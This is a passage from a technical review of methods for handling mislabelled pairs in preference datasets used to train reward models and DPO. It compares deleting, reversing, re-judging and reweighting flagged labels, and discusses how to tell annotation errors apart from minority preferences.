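Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, used influence scores to choose which pairs to delete, but did not test reversing labels. They used about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, each labelled by crowd workers, and a reward model with 1 billion parameters. Their target set was 100 random validation pairs, so unlike Min and colleagues, they weren't targeting a particular bias. They deleted the pairs with the most harmful average scores, retrained the model from the start,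 and tested it on 1,000 other pairs.

Deleting the 10% of pairs with the worst influence scores raised accuracy by 1.5%, the largest gain at any deletion rate, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, the margin of error is about three points. More encouragingly, deleting 10% by influence score did better than deleting 10% at random, and after removing 15% of the data the model was about as accurate as one trained on all of it.

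To save computing power, they also left out the original posts, so the reward model received only the two summaries. It could compare their style but had little chance of detecting a factual mistake. If an annotator had preferred the clumsier but more accurate summary, the label would have looked wrong. This is a hard test for any detector, and its results are weak evidence of how well influence scores would work with the full text.

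### When reversal beat deletion

The strongest evidence for reversal comes from Skywork AI's reward models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million public preference pairs and cleaned them in two stages. In the first, which covered up to a million pairs, people verified some labels with the help of search engines and language models, and a group of language models labelled other pairs after seeing similar ones that people had judged. In the second, reward models trained on these results screened the remaining pairs, and language models judged many of the doubtful ones. The process kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million.

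Liu and colleagues compared deletion and reversal directly. They trained one reward model without the rejected pairs and another with those pairs included with reversed labels, first after the initial data and then after each of eight rounds in the first stage. They then repeated the comparison with a process that used no human judgments. The table gives average scores on public reward-model tests after the last round.

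| Process | Original labels | Delete | Reverse | Times reversal scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With human guidance | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 9 of 9 |
| Without human guidance | 72.2 | 74.2 | 74.5 | 2 of 9 |

Reversing labels added 4 points to the gain from deleting pairs when people had guided the labelling. Without that guidance, reversing them made almost no difference at the end and was slightly harmful in most rounds.

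The most likely reason is flag precision. In the second stage, Liu and colleagues had people check a random sample of the reversed pairs, and the checkers agreed with 92% of the reversals. When two older Skywork reward models chose the pairs instead, people agreed with only 57% and 61%. By the break-even rule, reversal is better at 92% precision whenever the reward model still gives the recorded winner more than a 16% chance. At 60% precision, that chance would have to exceed 80%, which is implausible for a pair that a reward model has just rejected.

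Adding reversed pairs from the discarded pool also improved the final 8-billion-parameter reward model. Trained on only the 26 million kept pairs, the model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. A second version that also trained on the reversed pairs averaged 88.6 and scored higher on all seven.

Most of this data differs from a dataset like Anthropic-HH. Language models wrote the prompts, the responses or both in over 99% of the pairs, and people had originally labelled none of the pairs in the second stage. Liu and colleagues classify three quarters of the pairs as objective, often because the question has a checkable answer or asks for working code. Reversing the label on one of these pairs usually means overruling a program's judgment about a fact, which is easier to get right than overruling a person's judgment about tone. Liu and colleagues did no further checks on the reversed pool,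 and they warn that it may contain noisy judgments that the benchmarks don't reveal.

These findings also help to explain why reversal did badly in PrefCleanBench. According to Liu and colleagues' account of where the leading reward models came from, at least four of the benchmark's six voting models belong to the older Skywork family or derive from its models or data. If the voting models' joint flags were also right only about 60% of the time, deletion should have beaten reversal. Reversal usually scored lower even though URM, which has the same ancestry, should have favoured labels that agreed with the voting models, and reversal increases that agreement more than deletion does.

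### Asking for a second judgment

Someone can judge each flagged pair again, as Liu and colleagues did in their first stage, instead of reversing every flagged label. If annotators couldn't tell which response was better, for instance because both only asked the user to clarify a vague question, they discarded the pair.

A second judgment is only useful if it is better than the first. Liu and colleagues tested three ways of having people rejudge pairs, starting from a reward model with an average score of 71.0. The score rose by 0.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses. It rose by 1.1 when they also saw a language model's notes on the type of task and on what a good answer should contain. It rose by 3.2 with the full procedure, which let them search the web, run code and consult language models. The annotators worked on a different subset of pairs each time, and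 reward models trained on these subsets had already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4 gain may be due to chance. Asking another person to repeat the original task may therefore achieve very little.

Second judgments cost less from stronger models than from human annotators. Yeh and Li paid about $350, or a fifth of a cent per pair, to have GPT-4o judge all of Anthropic-HH. Liu and colleagues paid between 10 and 70 cents for each human judgment, and their team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week. At those rates, checking the quarter of Anthropic-HH pairs with a negative mean margin would take three to five months and cost between $4,000 and $28,000.

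Replacing labels with GPT-4o's judgments did worse than no cleaning on all four datasets in PrefCleanBench. That version of GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and newer models would probably do better. Liu and colleagues measured how often different annotators matched their verified labels. Language models working alone matched 75% of the labels on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones. People working without language models matched 81% and 76%. Language models that had seen similar pairs with human labels did best, at 93% and 84%. The verified labels came from people who could consult language models, which may favour the methods that use language models.

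A second judgment of the flagged pairs can be worth paying for even if it is sometimes wrong. In the earlier example, 2,000 of 10,000 pairs have wrong labels, and a detector flags 1,600 of the wrong labels and 2,400 of the right ones. Suppose the new judge is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the first annotator. The last column uses the bound from the previous section, under which $n$ pairs with an error rate of $e$ are about as useful as $n(1-2e)^2$ pairs without errors.

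| Treatment of the 4,000 flagged pairs | Pairs left | Wrong labels | Worth in error-free pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 10,000 | 2,000 | 3,600 |
| Reverse all | 10,000 | 2,800 | 1,900 |
| Delete all | 6,000 | 400 | 4,500 |
| Judge again and keep only confirmed labels | 8,240 | 720 | 5,600 |
| Judge again and use the new label | 10,000 | 1,200 | 5,800 |

With these numbers, judging the flagged pairs again is more useful than deleting them all. When the new judgment contradicts a label, it makes little difference whether one reverses the label or drops the pair. At the prices above, human judgments would cost between $400 and $2,800. Replacing the labels on all 10,000 pairs would not make them more accurate, because the new judge is wrong as often as the original annotators.

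The calculation depends heavily on the new judge making different mistakes from the first. If both judges favour long answers, the new one will confirm many of the labels that most need correcting. If the new judge contradicts a label but both responses may be bad, deleting the pair is safer than reversing the label.

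## Does reweighting do better than deleting or relabelling?

Deleting or reversing all the flagged pairs treats every flag as equally reliable, whereas weights can vary with how reliable each flag is. In the few direct comparisons so far, reweighting has done slightly better than deletion in simulations, and more clearly better when a target set determined the weights. Even fewer studies compare reweighting with relabelling, and no experiment seems to have applied all three treatments to the same flagged pairs.

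The push formula shows when a weight should help. Suppose again that a share $a$ of the flagged labels is correct and that the reward model gives the recorded winners a probability of $p$. The right average push is $a-p$, and a pair with weight $w$ pushes by $w(1-p)$, so the ideal weight is

$$w = \frac{a-p}{1-p} \quad \text{if } a > p, \qquad w = 0 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

For the 100 flagged pairs that Min and colleagues had people check, the ideal weight is 0.22, given $a = 0.455$ and an assumed $p$ of 0.3. If the labels are right less often than the model predicts, the best weight is 0, which is deletion, and only relabelling can do better. Reweighting can therefore beat deletion only on pairs whose labels are right more often than the model predicts, and only if the weight is roughly correct. The weight can be based on an assumed error rate, the model's disagreement with the label,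 or a target set.

### One correction for every pair

The simplest methods assume that every label has the same chance $e$ of being reversed. Conservative DPO mixes the loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite label, while Chowdhury and colleagues' correction, called rDPO, subtracts the second from the first:

$$\ell_{\text{cons}} = (1-e)\,\ell(m) + e\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + e\,m,$$

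$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m) - e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e} = \ell(m) - \frac{e}{1-2e}\,m.$$

The shorter forms follow from $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$. They show that conservative DPO penalises large margins and rDPO rewards them.

To see why rDPO works on average, take a pair whose margin is $m$ when the label is right. With probability $1-e$ training uses the formula as written, and with probability $e$ it uses the formula with $-m$ in place of $m$. In the average, the terms with $\ell(-m)$ cancel and the rest is

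$$\frac{(1-e)^2 - e^2}{1-2e}\,\ell(m) = \ell(m),$$

which is the loss on the correct label. The drawback is that the reward for a larger margin never runs out. At $e = 0.4$ every pair pushes with a strength between 2 and 3, whether its label is right or wrong.

A third option is to train the model to maximize the probability of the recorded label under the assumed error rate $e$. The loss is $-\log[(1-e)\,\sigma(m) + e\,\sigma(-m)]$. J. B. Copas proposed this approach for yes-or-no data in 1988. The table compares the pushes at $e = 0.2$.

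| p | Ordinary loss | Conservative DPO | rDPO | Copas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.31 | 0.06 |
| 0.12 (the car pair) | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 0.88 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The Copas loss assumes a single error rate for all pairs but weights them differently. A pair's influence on training falls back towards zero when the model strongly contradicts its label, because such a label is probably an error. Statisticians call a loss with this property redescending.

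Kong, Xu and colleagues compared conservative DPO and rDPO with relabelling in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (2024). They trained a language model on about 50 verified pairs, then looked for pairs where the model gave the labelled winner a lower probability than the loser. They added the most clear-cut pairs to the model's training data, correcting labels where necessary, and repeated the process. Finally, they reversed all the labels the model had marked as wrong. The table gives their accuracy scores for phi-2, a small language model, with 10% or 40% of the original labels reversed at random.

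| Method | Golden HH, 10% | Golden HH, 40% | OASST1, 10% | OASST1, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 93.2% | 55.0% | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| Conservative DPO | 97.2% | 66.7% | 67.3% | 49.2% |
| rDPO | 96.5% | 84.6% | 64.0% | 45.2% |
| Relabelling | 98.2% | 96.4% | 71.3% | 68.5% |

Golden HH is easy for this purpose because its winners and losers come from visibly different sources, and a few examples are enough to learn the difference. On OASST1, a harder set of conversations written by volunteers, both uniform corrections mostly did worse than plain DPO, while relabelling still helped a good deal. Kong and colleagues' result favours relabelling over a uniform correction, but they didn't test weights that differ between pairs.

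### A weight from the model's own disagreement

ROPO learns a weight for each pair but fixes the total weight to keep the effective size of the training data constant. If no weight can exceed 1, the weighted loss is smallest when the pairs with the lowest losses have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0. ROPO's weighting is therefore close to deleting the high-loss pairs, except that a pair can return later in training. Hölder-DPO needs no separate weights, because its redescending loss reduces the influence of labels that the model strongly contradicts.

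RW-DPO, the reweighting method of Luo and colleagues, puts deletion, reweighting and reversal on one scale. Write $v$ for the reliability weight defined earlier. The loss is

$$-\log\bigl[\,v\,\sigma(m) + (1-v)\,\sigma(-m)\,\bigr], \qquad \text{push} = \frac{(2v-1)\,p\,(1-p)}{v\,p + (1-v)(1-p)}.$$

At $v = 1$ the push is $1-p$, as in ordinary training. At $v = \tfrac12$ it is 0, as after deletion, and at $v = 0$ it is $-p$, as after reversal. The Copas loss is the special case where every pair has $v = 1-e$.

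If training could choose $v$ freely, it would set $v$ to 0 for every pair with a negative margin. The model would then reverse every label it disagreed with and learn from its own opinions. RW-DPO prevents this with a penalty on $u = -\log v$, which is 0 for a trusted pair and grows as trust falls:

$$P(u) = \begin{cases} \lambda u - \dfrac{u^2}{2b} & \text{if } u \le b\lambda,\\[4pt] \dfrac{b\lambda^2}{2} & \text{if } u > b\lambda.\end{cases}$$

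The penalty starts with a slope of $\lambda$, so mild disagreement isn't enough to move a weight away from 1. It levels off at $b\lambda^2/2$, so a complete reversal has a finite cost and strong disagreement can outweigh it. This is the same idea as the penalty on shifts in She and Owen's outlier model. Training then alternates between the weights and the model:

1. Train with ordinary DPO and set every $v$ to 1.
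2. Divide each margin by a robust measure of the spread of all margins, which gives $z$, and compute the agreement $g = \tanh(z/2)$. It runs from −1, when the model firmly contradicts the label, to 1.
3. Set $v$ to 1 if $g \ge 0$. Otherwise compute $\kappa = \max(0,\ \lambda + \tfrac1b \log v)$ from the current weight and replace $v$ with
$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\kappa\,(1-g)}{2\,|g|\,(1+\kappa)}\right\}.$$
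4. Train the model with the new weights and return to step 2.

If the spread of margins is 1, the car pair's margin of −2 gives $g = -0.76$. With the penalty that Luo and colleagues used for a language model ($\lambda = 1.34$, $b = 3.95$), the pair's weight drops from 1 to 0.66, then to 0.64, and stays there if the margin doesn't change. This cuts the push from 0.88 to 0.08, which nearly deletes the pair even though its weight is still 0.64. With a penalty meant for finding reversed labels ($\lambda = 1.72$, $b = 0.70$), the weight keeps falling until it reaches 0, and roadside assistance becomes the winner.

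### How far the guarantee reaches

Luo and colleagues prove that, as the dataset grows, RW-DPO learns the right ranking rule and reverses nearly all of the wrong labels, even when a fixed share of labels is wrong. They assume that scores are weighted sums of a fixed number of features, that each label is either fully reliable or fully reversed, and that true margins grow faster than the detection limit of $\log n$. The threshold for lowering a weight must also shrink towards zero. A related result covers some of their simulation settings, but neither result covers the language-model experiments.

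The most demanding condition is that the ordinary DPO fit must already point in roughly the right direction, which it usually does when label errors are random. But if a minority of wrong labels all favour one irrelevant feature, they can pull the ordinary fit towards that feature, and RW-DPO then stays near that fit. Reweighting can reinforce the model's early mistakes because it gives correct labels that the early model contradicts too little weight to correct it.

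The simulations compare reweighting directly with deletion, using a trimmed fit that drops the pairs the model explains worst. The table shows the angle between the learned and true feature weights, averaged over many settings. This angle determines how well the model ranks responses.

| Which labels were reversed | Ordinary fit | Trimming | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 21.9° | 21.9° | 21.7° |
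| Mostly those with a high value of an irrelevant, skewed feature | 33.9° | 33.0° | 32.4° |
| Only those with a clearly better response | 8.6° | 5.4° | 5.3° |

RW-DPO beat trimming by less than one degree each time. In the second row, no method recovered the right direction once 40% of the labels were wrong. The random errors in the first row hardly changed the angle but shrank the scores, so RW-DPO mainly restored their size.

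Reweighting had a larger advantage over trimming when no labels were wrong. The error in the feature weights, relative to their true size, was then 0.16 for the ordinary fit, 0.18 for RW-DPO and 0.72 for trimming. RW-DPO therefore had a much lower "premium", Anscombe's term for the accuracy a method loses on clean data in exchange for protection against bad data.

### Language models trained on reversed labels

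Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs after randomly reversing up to 30% of the labels. A reward model compared this model's answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. A win rate of 50% means the two were equally good.

| Method | 0% reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
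| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO's win rate didn't fall as the labels got worse, although the method never reversed a label in these runs. The penalty kept every weight above about 0.54, and the weights of flagged pairs averaged roughly 0.75.

Finding the wrong labels probably does not explain this success. PLC-DPO, which mixes the losses for a correct, a reversed and a tied label, did equally well even though its corrections fell on reversed pairs no more often than chance. RW-DPO targeted reversed pairs better, with 26–51% of its total correction on them, but gained almost nothing from doing so. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been deliberately reversed. They may help mainly by preventing difficult pairs from influencing training too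 much.

RW-DPO looks worse as a reward model. With 30% of the labels reversed, it ranked 61.2% of unaltered test pairs correctly, compared with 65.3% for ordinary DPO and 66.9% for conservative DPO, which had the lowest win rate. The experiment also had no deletion baseline, so it can't show whether dropping the flagged pairs would have worked as well. In an earlier evaluation by its developers, PLC-DPO had a higher win rate than ROPO, but this is only indirect evidence against deletion.

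### Errors that follow a pattern

Both Kong and colleagues and Luo and colleagues reversed language-model labels at random, but real annotators probably err more on some pairs than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* tested the same kinds of correction on errors that depended on features such as length. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels reversed, a language model with 1 billion parameters ranked 51.9% of test pairs correctly after DPO, 54.1% after ROPO, 53.9% after conservative DPO and 47.7% after rDPO, compared with 50% for guessing. When errors follow a pattern the model can learn, its predictions come to match the wrong labels, so comparing predictions with labels no longer reveals the errors.

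*When Human Preferences Flip* proposes FA-DPO, which reached 70.8%. It uses the Copas loss but predicts a separate error rate for each pair from the pair's features. However, the test suits FA-DPO unusually well because the experimenters reversed every pair whose simulated chance of error exceeded 0.8. The errors therefore followed an almost fixed rule about features, which is the kind of rule FA-DPO learns. Real errors are probably neither this predictable nor purely random.

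Two other methods allow for errors that vary between examples, although both use labels of "good" or "bad" on single responses instead of preference pairs. SelectiveRM, the optimal transport method of Pan and colleagues, matches recorded labels with the model's predictions. A match gets a higher penalty if the responses differ in meaning or if the label contradicts the prediction. The method matches only a set share of the data, keeping the total penalty as low as possible, and the examples left over have no effect on that training step. This is a soft kind of deletion, and it works best when the share left over is close to the true error rate. SelectiveRM assumes that correct labels agree with the labels of similar responses, which fails if the errors are consistent too.

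The other method comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*. It estimates two error rates for each response $x$: $\mu(x)$, the chance that a good response has the label "bad", and $\nu(x)$, the chance of the opposite error. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ are the ordinary losses for the labels "good" and "bad", the corrected loss for a response labelled "good" is

$$\frac{(1-\nu(x))\,\ell_1 - \mu(x)\,\ell_0}{1-\mu(x)-\nu(x)}.$$

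When both rates equal $e$, this is the rDPO correction. CleanRM learns the rates from a small set of verified labels, 5% of the training data in the main experiments. It fits them to make the corrected labels agree with verified labels on responses of similar meaning.

The table gives the share of variation in the true labels that each model explained after training on labels with simulated errors. A negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

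| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| One error rate for all responses | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Replacing a single error rate with separate ones made a large difference. CleanRM also beat SelectiveRM on all three datasets, which is some evidence for correcting examples rather than excluding them, but unlike SelectiveRM, it had verified labels to learn from. Those labels may not explain the whole gap, since the best competing method with access to them scored only about as well as SelectiveRM.

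CleanRM's notion of an error is debatable. In one of its illustrations, one reply offers practical help and the other offers empathy and reassurance. Pan and colleagues describe both as appropriate, yet they treat the practical reply as truly preferred and count votes for the other as noise.

### Learning the weights from a target set

A developer with trusted data can also look for weights that improve the reward model on that data, without identifying which labels are wrong. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learn a weight for every training pair in this way. To do so, they need the metagradient, which is the rate at which the trained model's loss on the trusted data would change if a given pair had counted slightly more in training.

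It is easiest to follow when training consists of a single step. A step of size $\eta$ moves the model's parameters from $\theta$ to

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \sum_i w_i \nabla \ell_i .$$

Raising $w_i$ a little shifts the new parameters by a small multiple of $-\eta\nabla\ell_i$, so the target loss $L_T$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L_T}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\,\nabla L_T(\theta')^{\top}\,\nabla \ell_i .$$

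The rate is negative if the pair and the target set pull the parameters in similar directions, and the pair should then count for more. This is almost the influence score without the Hessian. In a long training run, however, a small change in an early step alters every later one. The computation therefore works backwards from the last step to the first and adds up all these effects with the chain rule. Unlike an influence score, the result doesn't assume that training has settled at a single smooth minimum. The full procedure is:

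1. Give every pair a weight of 1 and train the reward model for one segment, often a tenth of a full run.
2. Measure the loss on the target set and work backwards through the segment to get the metagradient for each pair.
3. Lower the weights of pairs that raise the target loss and raise the weights of pairs that reduce it, without letting any weight fall below 0.
4. Train the next segment with the new weights. After the last segment, start again from the original model and keep the weights.

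Working backwards through only one step at a time is cheaper, but Driss and colleagues found that it did significantly worse.

### Results on Arena votes

The full training set had about 156,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The target set for the main experiment had 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and coding (STEM), labelled by qualified annotators or by checking the answers. The test set was separate and the same size. The reward model had 0.5 billion parameters.

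Driss and colleagues compared the learned weights with three methods that score each pair's effect on the target set and delete the pairs with the worst scores. The weighted model reached a test loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best deletion method, TRAK, which kept 90% of the pairs. A model that gives every answer a 50% chance has a loss of 0.693. The weighted model typically gave the recorded winner a probability of 56%, compared with 54% for the TRAK model. Learned weights also gave a lower loss on three smaller training sets, by 0.025 to 0.033.

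This is the clearest evidence that reweighting beats deletion on real preference pairs, but some of the advantage may come from more accurate scoring of the pairs, since the deletion methods use approximate influence estimates and the weights come from exact metagradients. A cleaner test would delete the pairs with the lowest learned weights and retrain.

When the three methods deleted 90% of the pairs, the test loss rose to between 1.02 and 1.76, far worse than guessing. The pairs they kept favoured shorter responses. The shorter response had won in 40% of all the pairs, but in 81% of those kept by TracIn, 57% of those kept by influence functions and 45% of those kept by TRAK. Driss and colleagues describe the kept preferences as skewed towards longer responses, which contradicts these counts from their own paper.

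A reward model trained on such a subset could learn that shorter is better and then make confident errors when the winner is long. That can't be the whole explanation, because influence functions had a much milder skew than TracIn and a slightly higher loss. Each remaining pair also appeared ten times to keep the amount of training equal, which may have encouraged memorisation. The length counts cover only the deletion methods, so it is unclear whether the learned weights are also higher for pairs with short winners.

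In another experiment, Driss and colleagues added 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users. These votes made the reward model worse, especially when there were few human votes. Using learned weights reversed this effect in almost every case. The procedure had no information about which votes were flagged, but it gradually lowered their weights.

The weights also made labels from a language model more useful. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human voters on 68% of pairs. Adding 110,000 of its labels to 45,000 human votes did not improve on the human votes alone when all labels counted equally, but the same mixture gave the best results when the labels had learned weights. Reweighting did better here than deleting all the AI labels, because some of them were worth keeping.

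### What learned weights cost

RW-DPO adds only one short formula per pair, and after a single pass through the data it had a higher win rate than DPO, conservative DPO and rDPO. A second pass made its flags more precise. Metagradients need much more compute. Learning weights for 77,000 pairs took about 58 GPU-hours and four complete training runs before the results justified the compute. The compute estimates for the deletion methods are lower, but they leave out preparing the scoring models and finding the best share of the data to keep.

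A developer can do this computation once and use the results for several models. Weights learned with the 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, without any new metagradients. Driss and colleagues also replaced the separate weights with a rule that calculates each weight from a numerical summary of the prompt and both responses. The rule has 4,609 parameters regardless of dataset size. They learned it from 45,000 human votes and a few thousand STEM pairs, then applied it to the full set of votes, most of which had not been used to learn it. It still improved the reward models at every size.

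Reweighting also requires trusted data, which the developer could use for ordinary training instead. Splitting the trusted data between the two uses worked best. Whatever the total number of STEM pairs, the test loss was lower with 250 as the target set and the rest added to the training data than with all of them used for one purpose.

Learned weights can also overfit the target set. In one run with a target set of 3,000 expert-level Arena votes, the first few updates improved the test loss, but later ones made it worse while the target loss kept falling. Driss and colleagues used another 100 pairs to decide when to stop. These pairs can reveal overfitting to particular examples, but not a bias they share with the target set, so the weights still depend on which annotators are trusted.

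## Can an annotation error be told from a minority preference?

A single label isn't enough to tell an annotation error from a minority preference, because a misclick and a careful but unpopular choice are recorded the same way. In *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) define an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as sloppiness or a misread instruction, as opposed to a legitimate difference in judgment. The distinction depends on the annotator's reason, which preference datasets rarely record. Xu et al. also note that the major public datasets have one annotator per pair or merge several answers into one label.

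### Three populations behind one split

Suppose 60% of annotators pick the detached reply to "God bless" and 40% pick the warm one. At least three populations could produce that split.

| Population | Two people agree | One person asked twice agrees | Best treatment of the warm labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers the detached reply, but 40% of answers are slips | 52% | 52% | reverse |
| 60% prefer the detached reply, 40% prefer the warm one, and nobody slips | 52% | 100% | leave alone |
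| 20% prefer the detached reply, and 80% have no preference and click at random | 52% | 60% | delete, with as many detached labels |

Hiring more annotators would make the estimate of the split more precise but wouldn't explain the split, because two annotators agree equally often in all three populations. The detection limit described earlier depends on the assumption that all faithful annotators share the same probabilities, but here even the meaning of "faithful" is uncertain.

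*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) models each annotator as having a stable hidden type. An annotator may prefer either response or neither, but a forced choice records "neither" as a vote for one of them. The paper proves that binary labels alone can't support decisions that depend on what the disagreement means, and works out which extra data would help. For instance, a "no preference" button would identify the third population in the table. The paper doesn't claim that every lasting disagreement reflects values worth preserving.

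### Asking the same person twice

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split a label into parts, as survey researchers do with answers to a questionnaire. For annotator $i$, item $j$ and occasion $t$, the label is

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the true label, $\beta_j$ is error from the difficulty of the item, $\rho_i$ is the annotator's stable tendency and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is momentary noise such as fatigue. Several annotators per item help to show which items are contested. If the dataset also records who gave each label, comparing one person's labels across many items reveals stable tendencies. Separating those tendencies from momentary noise requires asking the same person about the same item again.

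An annotator can answer consistently and still be wrong. In an example from Chew and colleagues, an annotator twice marks as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues offer a second version of the model, in which each annotator has their own true label, and a test of which version fits the data better. This test can show that annotators differ systematically, but the differences could come from values or from ignorance.

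Few preference datasets include retests. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. When they had first called one response only slightly better, they made the same choice again in 17 of 29 cases, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. They did so in 34 of the other 46 cases.

If each person has a fixed preference and slips independently on each occasion, 68% agreement between a person's first and second answers implies a slip rate of 20%. Two people with identical preferences who slipped that often would disagree 32% of the time, not far below the 37% disagreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers. The tasks differ and the retest is small, but much of the disagreement between annotators may come from individuals answering inconsistently.

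Retests can reveal a minority without settling how much its preference should count. Suppose everyone in one population picks response A over response B 55% of the time. In another, 90% of people pick A 61% of the time and the remaining 10% pick it only 1% of the time. A receives 55% of the labels in both, but under the Bradley-Terry model, the average score difference favours A by 0.20 in the first population and B by 0.06 in the second, because the small group's preference is so strong. Asking everyone twice would distinguish these two populations. But *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that for any fixed number of repeats, other populations produce identical data and have opposite average rankings.

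### Asking for reasons

Annotators' written reasons can reveal labelling errors that look like opinions. If an annotator chose the Car2Go answer and explained that it gave the roadside assistance number, the label would clearly be a mistake.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested whether annotators' reasons could help distinguish errors from real disagreement. Four annotators labelled 500 items according to whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it, or does neither, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written it. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still endorsed their own explanation.

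One text says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement says that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator thought the statement followed from the text and wrote "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper". In the second round, all four annotators, including the one who wrote it, rejected this explanation. Another annotator had called the statement a contradiction because the text mentions cents, not dollars. That annotator also withdrew the explanation, but two of the other three found it reasonable. Whether the contradiction label counts as an error therefore depends on whether we follow the annotator who gave it or most of the other annotators.

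The annotators identified their own errors in 188 of the 500 items. The table shows what happened to the remaining labels. An agreement score of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Labels kept | Agreement | Different labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those whose authors still endorsed them | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those that most of the other annotators endorsed | 0.69 | 1.28 |

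Self-review removed about a third of the labels in excess of one per item, so annotators still defended most of the variation. Peer review removed nearly two thirds, but it reintroduces majority rule, which can reject a minority view as well as an error. Of the rejected explanations for "neither", 60% were rejected only by peers.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested ways of finding the errors automatically, counting the errors among the 100 labels each method ranked as most suspect. Random selection would find 15. Ranking labels by how few of 100 earlier crowd workers had chosen them found 35. Ranking by the other annotators' votes on the explanations found 47. GPT-4, which also saw the explanations, found 46, and today's models would probably do better. The best method based on how a classifier learned the labels found about 24.

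Nearly all the false alarms from the better detectors (the GPT models and the methods based on human votes) were valid labels on items with more than one valid answer. At most 11 of their top 100 flags were neither errors nor labels of this kind.

Reasons are harder to use with preferences, because a colleague can check an inference against the text but can't check "I liked the warmer reply" in the same way. Xu and colleagues conclude that reasons help to explain disagreement but don't fully solve the identification problem. The two rounds also took about 20 minutes of annotator time per item, so this method suits a sample of flagged pairs better than a whole dataset.

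### What people disagree about in preference data

The type of question can help indicate whether a disagreement is an error. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place labelling tasks on a scale from observable facts, such as how often a name appears in a document, to judgments that draw on personal beliefs. They treat disagreement about facts as noise and disagreement about personal judgments as mostly information, with some noise. Preference datasets contain both kinds of disagreement, sometimes within one pair.

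In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets with several annotators per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They restored the high-disagreement examples that the original HelpSteer2 release had left out. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

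The table gives the share of diverging pairs to which they assigned each cause. A pair could have several.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
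| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not annotator error. The table supports this less well than it seems to. The category "Errors in a response" covers responses with something false or broken in them, which annotators may have missed or weighed differently. No category covers an annotator who clicked without thinking. Three of the researchers assigned the causes by reading the pairs, with moderate agreement, and didn't ask the annotators. Since most pairs of responses differ in length or formatting, the researchers could have found a plausible cause even for a random click.

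Pairs on which annotators strongly preferred opposite responses are better evidence of real disagreement, because people seem less likely to reverse a strong preference when asked again. Such pairs made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. The earlier study by Yeh and colleagues, in which annotators explained their choices, also traced very little of the disagreement to mislabelling.

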